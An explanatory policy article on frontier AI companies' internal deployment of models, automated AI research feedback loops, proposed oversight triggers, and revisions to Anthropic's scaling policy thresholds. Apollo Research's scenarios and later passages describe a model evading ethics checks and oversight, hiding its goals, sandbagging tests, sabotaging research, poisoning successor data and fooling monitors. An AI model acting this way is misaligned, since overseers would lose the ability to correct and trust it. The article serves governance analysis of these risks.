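# Internal deployment and automated AI research as triggers for heightened AI oversight

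## What internal deployment is and why it might call for safeguards

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment, or release, means making it available to customers or the public. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind often use a new model for their own coding and experiments before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for about six months before its release in 2023.

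Most rules for frontier AI apply when a model is released. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this to product regulation, where a maker's duties begin when a product reaches the market. A model that helps to build its own successor may matter a great deal before it is released, and perhaps even if it never is. Researchers, companies and legislators have therefore asked whether internal use should be a trigger, meaning a condition that obliges someone to add safeguards, report or stop.

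On a strict reading of the usual definition, a model stops being internally deployed once the company sells it, even if it still does sensitive work in the company's own training pipeline. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, avoid this problem by defining internally deployed models by their tasks. A model counts if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not outsiders can use it too. They focus on a model's position, meaning what it can reach and influence through its access, its permissions and people's reliance on it.

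### How internal use differs from release

Before release, a company normally trains a model to refuse harmful requests, adds content filters and restricts what users may do. Some of these safeguards may be missing inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company knows its users and controls the machines, so it can accept more risk in return for better performance. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a further reason to expect this gap to persist. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, and companies face less reputational pressure to polish a tool that only staff see than a public product.

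Internal and external deployment also differ in access. A customer sends requests through a metered, logged interface. An internal system may be able to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, call on other AI systems and launch training runs (the long computations that produce new models). Employees may be able to rewrite its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request). Stix and colleagues warn that, without deliberate limits, a model could even have permission to change its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the mechanisms that oversee it, or those of its successors.

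Work done inside the company is also worth more. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive staff a frontier company has, so automating their work is an obvious use for its best model. Outsiders can learn about a released model from user complaints, independent research and press coverage, but they know only what the developer chooses to disclose about an internal one. An internal model may also change week by week, with no version number to mark when an earlier safety assessment went out of date.

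It is harder to say how large these differences are in practice. Stix and colleagues call much of their comparison speculative, and in April 2025 they found no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had. Internal use also has some safety advantages, because a company can log everything its own staff and models do and withdraw a tool in an afternoon.

### How far companies rely on their own models

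Anthropic has since reported, in its prospectus for a stock market listing, that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the company does not specify what counts as a contribution.

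Code is only part of research, so a large increase in code can bring a much smaller increase in research progress. According to an earlier Anthropic figure, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, argues that if each line was as good and concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa describes this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

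A second figure measures research more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Claude led an estimated 26% of this work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). In February the share was below 1%. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level instruction while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the publication, Claude at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

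The method deserves some caution because it relied on Claude to measure how much work Claude had automated. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large enough that a good deal of rating error would not explain it, provided that the error did not change between the two dates. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would check such figures.

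Software does nearly all of the monitoring of this work, while people set the rules and see the worst cases. The same publication reports that in August, Anthropic's live monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system reviews finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its employees used Claude in about 60% of their work and that most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. Other companies are moving the same way but have published less detail. Google was using AI to generate over a quarter of its new code in 2024, and OpenAI set goals of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The commercial motive is strong. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,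 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that having AI improve AI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

### The research feedback loop

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering work that produces better AI systems. The worry about it rests on a loop:

1. A company trains a model and gives it to its own researchers.
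2. The model takes over part of their work, for instance writing experiment code, grading answers or building practice environments for later models. One company employee described using internal tools to generate around a thousand such environments, far more than one person could make.
3. The extra work yields better training methods and data.
4. The company uses these to train a stronger model, which takes over a larger part of the work, and the cycle repeats.

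*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two dangers that grow each time AI systems help build their successors: people understand and check less of the research, and they have less time to respond to its results.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast new improvements become harder to find. A simple model represents this with one number, *r*. Research effort is the total research done so far, and efficiency is the useful work AI gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of research effort yields *r* doublings of efficiency. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

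With *r* = 0.5, total effort must grow fourfold for efficiency to double. The next doubling then requires four times as much work as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes twice as long. With *r* = 2, total effort needs to grow by only 41%. The next doubling then requires 1.41 times as much work at twice the speed, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The values of *r* below are illustrations, not estimates.

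| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to reach 16 times the efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 15 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 2 years 7 months |

When *r* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing, and when *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even with no additional chips or people. For *r* = 2, the time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Some physical limit would stop the process before that happened, but the model does not show where.

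The main objection is that researchers must test ideas with experiments, which need computing power and can take weeks however many AI researchers are waiting for the result. The model can account for this by dropping the assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research speed. If a shortage of chips for experiments means that each doubling of efficiency gives only 0.4 of a doubling in research speed, or about 32%, the loop speeds up only if *r* multiplied by 0.4 is above 1. Even with *r* = 2, the product is 0.8, so the loop slows down.

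Tasks that AI cannot do impose a similar limit. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people do the remaining 20% at their old pace, the work as a whole becomes only five times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It is one reason a company can report that AI writes nearly all its code even though its research has not sped up proportionately.

Neither limit need be permanent. A more efficient training method also makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them, and the 20% may shrink as models improve. But both sides can play this game, as Toner and colleagues found when they brought together researchers, forecasters, officials and company staff in July 2025. Participants with strong views fell broadly into two groups: one expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, the other slower progress that would level off earlier. Behind these expectations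 lay four different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research, gains compound, and early bottlenecks give way.
- *Fizzle.* AI does a growing share, but each round of research returns too little to sustain the next, and capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law.* Some activities resist automation and hold back the whole, so people stay closely involved.
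- *Expanding pie.* Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The first camp can treat any bottleneck as temporary, and the second can treat any success as confined to tasks that were easy to automate. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. Anthropic's later figures support this conclusion, since a jump to 26% is consistent with both an approaching explosion and rapid automation of the easy tasks before progress stalls. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also consider the extent and ultimate effects of automation uncertain. They doubt that existing data, which come mostly from capability tests, reflect what happens in real research. The participants did broadly agree that an explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

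### What a trigger could rest on

Release is the most familiar trigger for oversight. It is public and has a date, so nobody needs to argue about whether it has occurred. But oversight that begins at release misses all the internal use before it, and never begins if a company keeps its best model internal.

A trigger can instead be based on capability, so that safeguards begin when a model reaches a stated threshold on some ability, such as doing the work of a researcher. Several companies already include automated AI research among the thresholds in their frontier safety policies, their published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. This kind of trigger can act early, because a model must be able to do a job before anyone relies on it for that job. Its weakness is that models can become too capable for existing tests to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes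 how AI systems went from scoring about 20% in 2024 on a test of reproducing published research to mastering it fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

A trigger could instead depend on a model's position, meaning which of the company's systems it can access and change. The same model poses little danger in a closed test environment and more once it can alter training data or start a training run. A trigger based on position would apply when a company grants such access, even to a model that is not its most capable. That moment is hard to identify because companies connect models to their systems one permission at a time. Kwon and Casper also observe that when one AI system can invoke others and modify their code, it becomes hard to say where "the system" ends.

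If the concern is runaway progress, a rule could also track the pace of progress itself. Acceleration is the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier baseline rate, and the rule could require action when it reaches, say, a factor of two. This would address the loop directly, but the effect may appear in finished models only after the research that caused it, and the company holds the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

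A fixed calendar avoids these judgements because the company reports every quarter, whatever has happened. Charnock and colleagues suggest a mixed schedule for test scores, with a report at each major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A calendar works best when progress is steady. In the accelerating case above, each quarterly report at first covers a fourth of a doubling, but soon covers most of one.

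Finally, a company could wait to apply safeguards until it observes one of its models showing misalignment, that is, pursuing goals or using means that its developers did not intend. The case for waiting is that safeguards slow down valuable work, and an actual incident is better evidence than a forecast. When Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, researchers had seen frontier models scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of their own, but the scheming was incompetent and had appeared in controlled settings.

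A capable scheming model would hide its scheming, so its record would look exactly like that of a model with nothing to hide. The first clear sign might come when people could no longer correct it. More ordinary faults may also be found too late. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many faults of internal systems only through using them. By then the model may already have worked on its successor, and withdrawing it would not repair any damage to that successor. Charnock and colleagues list ways a misaligned or compromised research model could do damage, including distorting safety research and poisoning the data used to train the next model.

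None of this establishes that the benefits of early safeguards outweigh the drawbacks. If *r* is low and experiments are slow, a company that waits for an incident will probably have time to respond, and restricting its researchers in advance would achieve little. If *r* is high, a company that waits could lose its chance to respond. Rule-makers don't know which case applies, but they still have to decide whether internal use alone should trigger safeguards and, if so, under which of these conditions.

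## The first proposals: METR's essay and Apollo Research's report

### Calls for disclosure in 2024

The earliest proposals asked companies for information and left them free to use their models as they liked. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily agreed to assess the risks of their models, including, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how these promises fit together. It discusses information such as a company's security measures and how many weeks testers will have with a model. The exception for commercial information is wide, because even the existence of an unreleased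 model is commercially sensitive.

That October, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a more definite trigger in their TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed weeks before, but agreed that the public could not debate AI policy without knowing what companies were building. Under their proposal, a company would tell the public when it first observed that a model had reached a major new capability, as defined in the company's own safety plan. The company would not have to disclose how it had achieved the capability, and the government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

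This trigger could take effect before any employee had used the model for work. But the company would both set the threshold and check whether it had been reached, so a company that tested less would have less to announce. Anonymity would also offer little protection, since Ball and Kokotajlo name four companies at the frontier and each rival would have only three candidates to consider.

They also wanted companies to protect whistleblowers and to publish both the goals they train models to follow and their safety cases, which are written arguments that a model will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact the safety cases and would not need a regulator to approve them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), published the same week, proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society.

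### METR's argument for acting before release

METR's January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, went beyond disclosure and addressed what companies should do before using a model themselves. METR noted that most safety policies then centred on testing before release, and objected that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, through theft, misuse by employees, or the model's own actions. Testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, because the main danger is to the customer. It also makes sense for AI if most of the harm comes from malicious users or mass adoption.

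A company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but METR points out that this does not remove the risk of theft, because the trained model's weights still exist. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) finds little about this risk that is specific to internal models, since stealing one is probably no easier than stealing one already on sale, and possibly harder. Theft is a reason for strong security from the end of training onwards, whether or not staff ever use the model, but a weaker reason for making internal deployment the trigger.

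An unreleased model may still be a better target for theft than a released one. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. If someone steals such a model, outsiders will not know what to defend against.

Misuse by employees does depend on internal access, so a test just before release cannot prevent it if staff have already had the model for weeks. Delaney and colleagues report that the period of purely internal use has generally shortened since GPT-4, although Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Shorter periods reduce this risk but do not remove it, since an employee with a helpful-only version may not need long to misuse it.

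METR's remaining concern is misalignment. A misaligned model could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines, or persuade people to help it. This risk is the best reason for tying safeguards to internal deployment, because the company's own research gives the model the access it needs. It is also a reason to begin earlier, because METR notes that a model could misbehave during training, before anyone has decided to deploy it.

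METR considers tests before release probably necessary, but its essay recommends that companies also test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It recommends that they forecast what future models will be able to do, and avoid building any that their safeguards cannot handle. It also calls for better monitoring, stronger security and published policies on internal use.

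The essay does not specify how many users make internal use "widespread" or who would enforce the rule. In March 2025 METR gave the US government a more regulatory version of the proposal. It advised officials to prepare two sets of requirements in case they became necessary: reporting and outside oversight above a threshold of scale, and stronger security and internal controls above a threshold of capability. It also asked the government to measure how far leading companies had automated their research.

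### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

To support its case, METR compares AI development with pathogen research and nuclear development, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys the products. The American rules for these fields, which Stix and colleagues examined in detail in Apollo Research's April 2025 report, largely support METR's claim.

A laboratory must register with the US health department before it can possess Ebola virus. It must also submit plans for security, biosafety and incident response, and undergo a security assessment by the Attorney General. A company that builds a reactor only for testing needs a construction permit and an operating licence, much as a commercial power station does. Companies need a permit to test new pesticides before selling them.

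The rules for new chemicals are more lenient. A manufacturer using small quantities for research must review what it knows about the health risks and warn anyone exposed. Before testing the product on a limited market, it must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency that the test poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and the maximum number of people exposed.

These rules are precedents for regulating products before they are sold, but in other respects they are harder to apply to AI. Officials know that Ebola is dangerous before a laboratory asks for it, whereas a company learns much of what a model can do only after training it. A permit required before training would therefore depend on a forecast of the model's abilities, and one required after training would come when the model could already be stolen.

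The chemical rules also suggest a graded approach, because they treat research leniently only when the quantities are small. A model in a closed test environment resembles that case, but thousands of copies working throughout a company's code do not.

For accidents, nuclear reactors are the weaker part of the comparison. Stix and colleagues put test reactors in an appendix because their danger is usually more local than that of, for example, a toxic chemical in the air and water. But METR is also concerned with theft, and stolen nuclear material can be taken far from the reactor.

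The precedents differ most from the AI proposals in who decides. In nearly every case above, a government agency must give permission first. Stix and colleagues nevertheless address their recommendations to companies and leave open whether government should intervene later.

### Apollo Research's two scenarios

Stix and colleagues build their recommendations around two scenarios. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company gives a capable model the broad task of improving its AI research. The model soon makes training three times cheaper, so staff trust it with larger projects and more computing power. Ethics reviews, legal checks and attempts to change its goal slow it down. Whenever it quietly gets round one of these obstacles, its results improve, which reinforces the behaviour. Over time it learns to acquire resources, avoid oversight and protect its goal while appearing cooperative. By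 the time anyone notices, millions of copies may be at work across the company and its partners, and staff may be unable to regain control.

For this to happen, the model must learn such strategies, hide them well and have enough access to act on them. The argument that a model might learn them relies on "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less interference. The hypothesis explains why such behaviour would be useful to a model, but not how likely training is to produce it.

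Evidence about hiding has grown since 2025. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Of the conditions, companies control access most directly, and several of Apollo's recommendations restrict it.

Stix and colleagues also consider a case in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and a new model raises this to nine times. A year's progress at the old rate would then take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but by the usual measure of acceleration the rate doubles, because the same progress takes half the time. Staff would have correspondingly less time to examine each model before its replacement arrived.

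The other scenario, an undetected concentration of power, does not require a misaligned model. A company's research accelerates through better software alone, so outsiders see no unusual purchases of chips or energy. Its AI workforce lets it outcompete ordinary firms, and regulators and unions cannot keep up. In the extreme version, an executive and a few trusted researchers use an unrestricted model to seize political power. With AI doing the planning, hacking and persuasion, they might not need the many people a traditional coup requires, any of whom might refuse or talk.

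This scenario is more speculative because it involves more steps. The company must gain a large lead without being noticed, its leaders must want to abuse that lead, and the state must be vulnerable, for instance because its armed forces rely on AI. Secrecy also depends on whether software alone can drive rapid progress. If a shortage of chips for experiments slows the feedback loop, a company that wants to keep accelerating will have to buy more hardware, and outsiders may notice.

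### The five recommendations

Stix and colleagues call their triggers "tripwires", and the company need not add restrictions until one is met. But the tests come before every internal deployment of a highly advanced model, so they are a regular cost. The proposal gives no cost estimates, so the last column below is inferred from the work involved.

| Recommendation | What sets it off | Who acts | Main costs |
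|---|---|---|---|
| Test for scheming and control it | A plan to use a new model internally; worrying results lead to restrictions | An internal deployment team, with outside experts | Delay, specialist staff, stronger security |
| Write internal usage policies | Approval of a model for internal use; stricter limits for more capable models | An oversight board writes them and the deployment team enforces them | Less use of the best model; vetting and training |
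| Set up an oversight framework | None: it is permanent, with extra audits after near misses or new findings | The company creates the team and the board | Salaries, record-keeping, less freedom for management |
| Share information selectively | Internal deployment, for staff; a national security concern, for government | The oversight board | Secure channels and a risk of leaks |
| Prepare for disasters | An incident that undermines the safety case | Company and government write the plan; an agency holds it | Planning, exercises, lost work after a false alarm |

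The scheming evaluation would check whether a model covertly pursues its own goals, while the control evaluation would assume that it does and check whether the safeguards stop it. Stix and colleagues treat scheming as a problem for every other test too, because a scheming model might deliberately do badly on, for example, a test of weapons knowledge to escape restrictions. The control evaluation is the more important safeguard because a capable schemer could also pass the scheming evaluation, and the control evaluation does not depend on detecting scheming.

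Security may be the largest expense. Stix and colleagues want a model's weights protected to at least the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND by the time the model can replace a top AI researcher. That would be hard to achieve. According to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic's chief executive expected human-level AI in 2026, but the company had no plan for reaching the security such AI would require by then.

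The usage policies would give full access to a small group of vetted staff and AI systems, and limited or no access to others, such as sales teams. The company might also cap the share of critical code that a model may write by itself. These limits would reduce the chance of insider misuse and the damage a scheming model could do, but they would also keep the best model from some of the people who could benefit most from it.

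The oversight board would decide whether to allow internal deployment at all. Its members could be independent experts or, as models become more dangerous, government officials. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, but they acknowledge that a board's effectiveness depends on its authority. They cite OpenAI's former board, which dismissed the company's chief executive. He returned within days, and most of the board's members left.

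Apollo's report and the 2024 proposals differ on disclosure. Stix and colleagues would tell staff and selected government agencies about a model's capabilities, but give the public only an outline of the company's safeguards, partly to avoid encouraging a race. Ball and Kokotajlo had warned against confining knowledge of such systems to AI companies and the top of the American government. Telling the state is a sensible remedy if the main fear is a company that overpowers it, but a poor one if officials might take part in the abuse, in which case wider publicity would offer more protection.

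### One imagined model under these rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and wants its 2,000 technical staff to use it. The dates, numbers and test results in this example are invented, but the steps follow the order of the procedure that Stix and colleagues set out.

At first, only the deployment team and a few outside experts have access. They find that the model sometimes conceals a mistake when under pressure to finish a task. This meets one of the company's triggers. The team adds monitoring, removes the model's permission to change training code, and tests whether the monitor catches attempts to evade it.

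On 12 March the team gives the board a report on the results and safeguards, along with an internal system card. The board asks for more tests of the concealed mistakes. On 22 March it approves the model for 60 researchers, who may use it for coding and experiments but not to generate training data for its successor. A person must review every change the model makes to critical code. The team opens access only after this approval. The researchers receive the system card, and a government agency may also receive it if the model raises national security concerns.

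During April the team logs how people use the model, and the board reviews the usage patterns. In May the company asks to extend access to all 2,000 technical staff. The board approves this for ordinary coding help but keeps the wider permissions for the original group. If the model later evades the monitor, that will undermine the safety case, and the disaster plan will take effect.

By June, the company has updated the model five times, and it is hard to say whether the full procedure should restart. Stix and colleagues want the team to keep reporting to the board on models that change gradually, but they do not specify how large a change should trigger a restart. Restarting after every update would take up nearly all of the board's time, but without any restarts, the 2,000 employees may end up using a model quite different from the one the board approved.

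The procedure also starts too late to address METR's concern about training. Many companies train models by having them carry out tasks with software tools, so a model could misbehave in February, before the deployment team had begun its tests.

### What companies would disclose

Earlier proposals said that companies should be more open about internal models but gave little guidance on what they should reveal. In a 2026 workshop paper, Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of disclosure and examine why a company might want to keep each one secret.

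| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores; how far the model is ahead of public ones; its share of the company's internal AI computing | Reveals research strategy and may provoke a race |
| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work on training systems people review | Reveals valuable working methods and may attract criticism |
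| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitor; results of misalignment tests | Could help attackers or a misaligned model |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids; planned responses to worrying behaviour | May expose weak procedures |

They generally propose disclosing at two levels. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details through secure channels. A company could delay disclosing that a new model exists, or report trends in computing instead of exact amounts. On safety measures, Charnock and colleagues say a company can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behaviour safely, but an adversary could exploit details of the safeguards that catch violations.

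Outside scrutiny can also improve security. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. This supports giving outside experts access, though not publishing the details.

Embarrassment is harder to deal with, because even if confidential reports protect a company from bad publicity, a regulator may still conclude that its practices are inadequate. Charnock and colleagues accept this and argue that the company benefits from finding its problems early. They also acknowledge that a duty to disclose could discourage a company from examining itself closely. If reports showed that one company had weak safeguards, its rivals could use this to excuse their own.

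For companies unwilling to disclose everything at once, they would give priority to four items:

- the behaviour the company watches for, and its planned response
- how the model's capabilities differ from those of public models
- the safeguards in place
- the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how

The last is especially useful because outsiders can track the number over time. If AI writes most of a company's code and people review a shrinking share of it, they understand less and less about how the next model is built.

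Charnock and colleagues would put the whole report on the same 90-day schedule as the test scores and require an earlier one if the company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in a system card, because some internal work is unconnected to any release. To define a significant change, they draw on Delaney and colleagues, who propose a new report when something invalidates the previous safety case. The required length would depend on how much had changed, from a full report after a major jump in capability to perhaps little more than a confirmation after an uneventful quarter.

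Delaney and colleagues would also put information about insider threats in a confidential annex, since a malicious employee could use a description of the defences as a guide.

The main weakness, which Charnock and colleagues recognise, is that outsiders without access to the models cannot readily check a report. They think a company has little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against the company. That deterrent works only if someone eventually discovers the truth, which is least likely for a model that never leaves the company.

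Even evaluators with access may be unable to tell the public much. In the online essay *Total research transparency would be nice*, someone who had just run a months-long project on loss-of-control risk at AI companies complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Confidential access can inform a regulator, but it contributes much less to the public debate that Ball and Kokotajlo wanted.

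### Objections from cost and competition

Paperwork is the simplest burden. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate how much there would be, but they expect most of it at the start, when a company must list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports could reuse test results and safety cases that the company already produces. This is plausible for a large developer with a safety team. Frequent changes would be more of a problem, and Charnock and colleagues worry that companies might rush their reports or fill them in badly.

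Delay could be a far greater burden. In the imagined case, the first researchers waited three weeks. If a company produces a new model every six months and its research stops during the wait, the delay adds about 12% to each cycle. If automated research shortens the cycle to one month, the same three weeks add 70%. The actual slowdown would be smaller, since staff can keep working with the previous model. But a review of fixed length delays research proportionally more as progress accelerates, which is also when the risks that justify the review are greatest. Companies would then be under pressure to shorten the review or let AI conduct it.

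A company that accepts such delays alone may fall behind one that does not. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* reflects this concern, supporting public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility". Anthropic's detailed proposal would have companies publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add a substantial new capability. If "deploy" means release, this would limit the burden on companies by leaving out the period before release, which worried METR and Apollo.

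Stix and colleagues reply that a government with insight into internal models might offer companies help with security, access to energy or faster permits in return. Such benefits could make voluntary cooperation worthwhile, but perhaps not for a company that believes a few weeks' lead will decide the race. A legal requirement like the one METR suggested in March 2025 would address that worry more directly, because it would impose the same delay on every company under the government's jurisdiction.

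Foreign competitors would not be covered. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a later and more ambitious proposal, therefore builds on an agreement between the United States and China that both could verify. It considers who should have access to secret algorithms, current training runs and, in real time, data centres. This disclosure would remove much of the advantage of racing in secret, but it would require companies to reveal the information that Charnock and colleagues let them keep confidential.

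## Anthropic's threshold for automated research and the safeguards tied to it

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary frontier safety policy that dates from September 2023, began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated capability, the company would apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), or hold the model back. Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since. The later versions define the danger more precisely but attach fewer obligations to it.

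### The first versions, 2024 and 2025

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model reached the threshold if it could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely, or if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used to train the best models, counting improvements in algorithms as added computing power. A model over the threshold would need at least ASL-3 security, which protects its weights from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic also expected to need a strong written case about the risk of misaligned goals.

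Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) separated the ability to do a junior researcher's job (AI R&D-4) from the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research as a whole (AI R&D-5). AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a document identifying the most immediate risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop thieves working for a state. The split allowed Anthropic to use a model as capable as a junior researcher before it had defences against foreign intelligence services.

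Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) quantifies dramatic acceleration as one year's gain equal to that of two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that in those years computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, and improvements made after training added another factor of 3. Together these give about 35-fold a year, so the threshold of two years' gain in one is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 was an informal guess, and a factor of 2 would have lowered the threshold to about 550-fold.

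The May version also narrowed ASL-3 security, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft. That is plausible, but it means that protection at this threshold depended mostly on the affirmative case, because defences against outside thieves do little to stop such a model.

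These early versions also required Anthropic to show that a model was well below a threshold, and to act as though the model had crossed it if the company could not. For automated research, Anthropic could at first do this by showing that the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, the company had to test for the full threshold.

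If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

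### The rewrites of 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its running notes on the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

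Two weeks later the company abolished AI R&D-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single threshold, a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which was essentially the old AI R&D-5. A model that could replace a junior researcher no longer triggered anything for that reason alone, and the company no longer had to write an affirmative case, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

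The burden of proof also changed. Before February, Anthropic treated the threshold as met if it could not rule out that a model could do this. Afterward, the company had to determine that the model could, so doubtful cases no longer counted.

Readers soon noticed that the new wording could refer to a doubling of either AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) specifies progress. It also adds a second way for AI to meet the threshold, by replacing the whole research staff, and changes the baseline to the rate of progress the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Anthropic described the update as minor, but it replaced a historical average, which anyone could estimate from public data, with a hypothetical rate that cannot be observed.

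In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added another baseline, the fastest progress the company had observed without much help from AI. The April version had also required that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", and Anthropic changed "could" to "seems likely to". It made these changes because of a case raised in discussion, in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but overall progress is steady or slowing.

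Suppose that in the best years before AI helped with research, models improved 9-fold a year. Chips then become scarce, which would cut the yearly gain to 3-fold without AI, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because two 3-fold years make a 9-fold gain. That would have met the threshold under the April baseline. It does not meet the threshold under the July baseline, because progress is no faster than in the best earlier years.

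Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue unchanged, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", the most explosive form of the feedback loop. That is a reasonable point to single out, but a company in this position would already depend on AI for half its progress, and its models would probably have wide access to its systems. Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet and leave that situation to other parts of the policy.

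### The test since July 2026

Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two things is true.

1. *Substitution.* Its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
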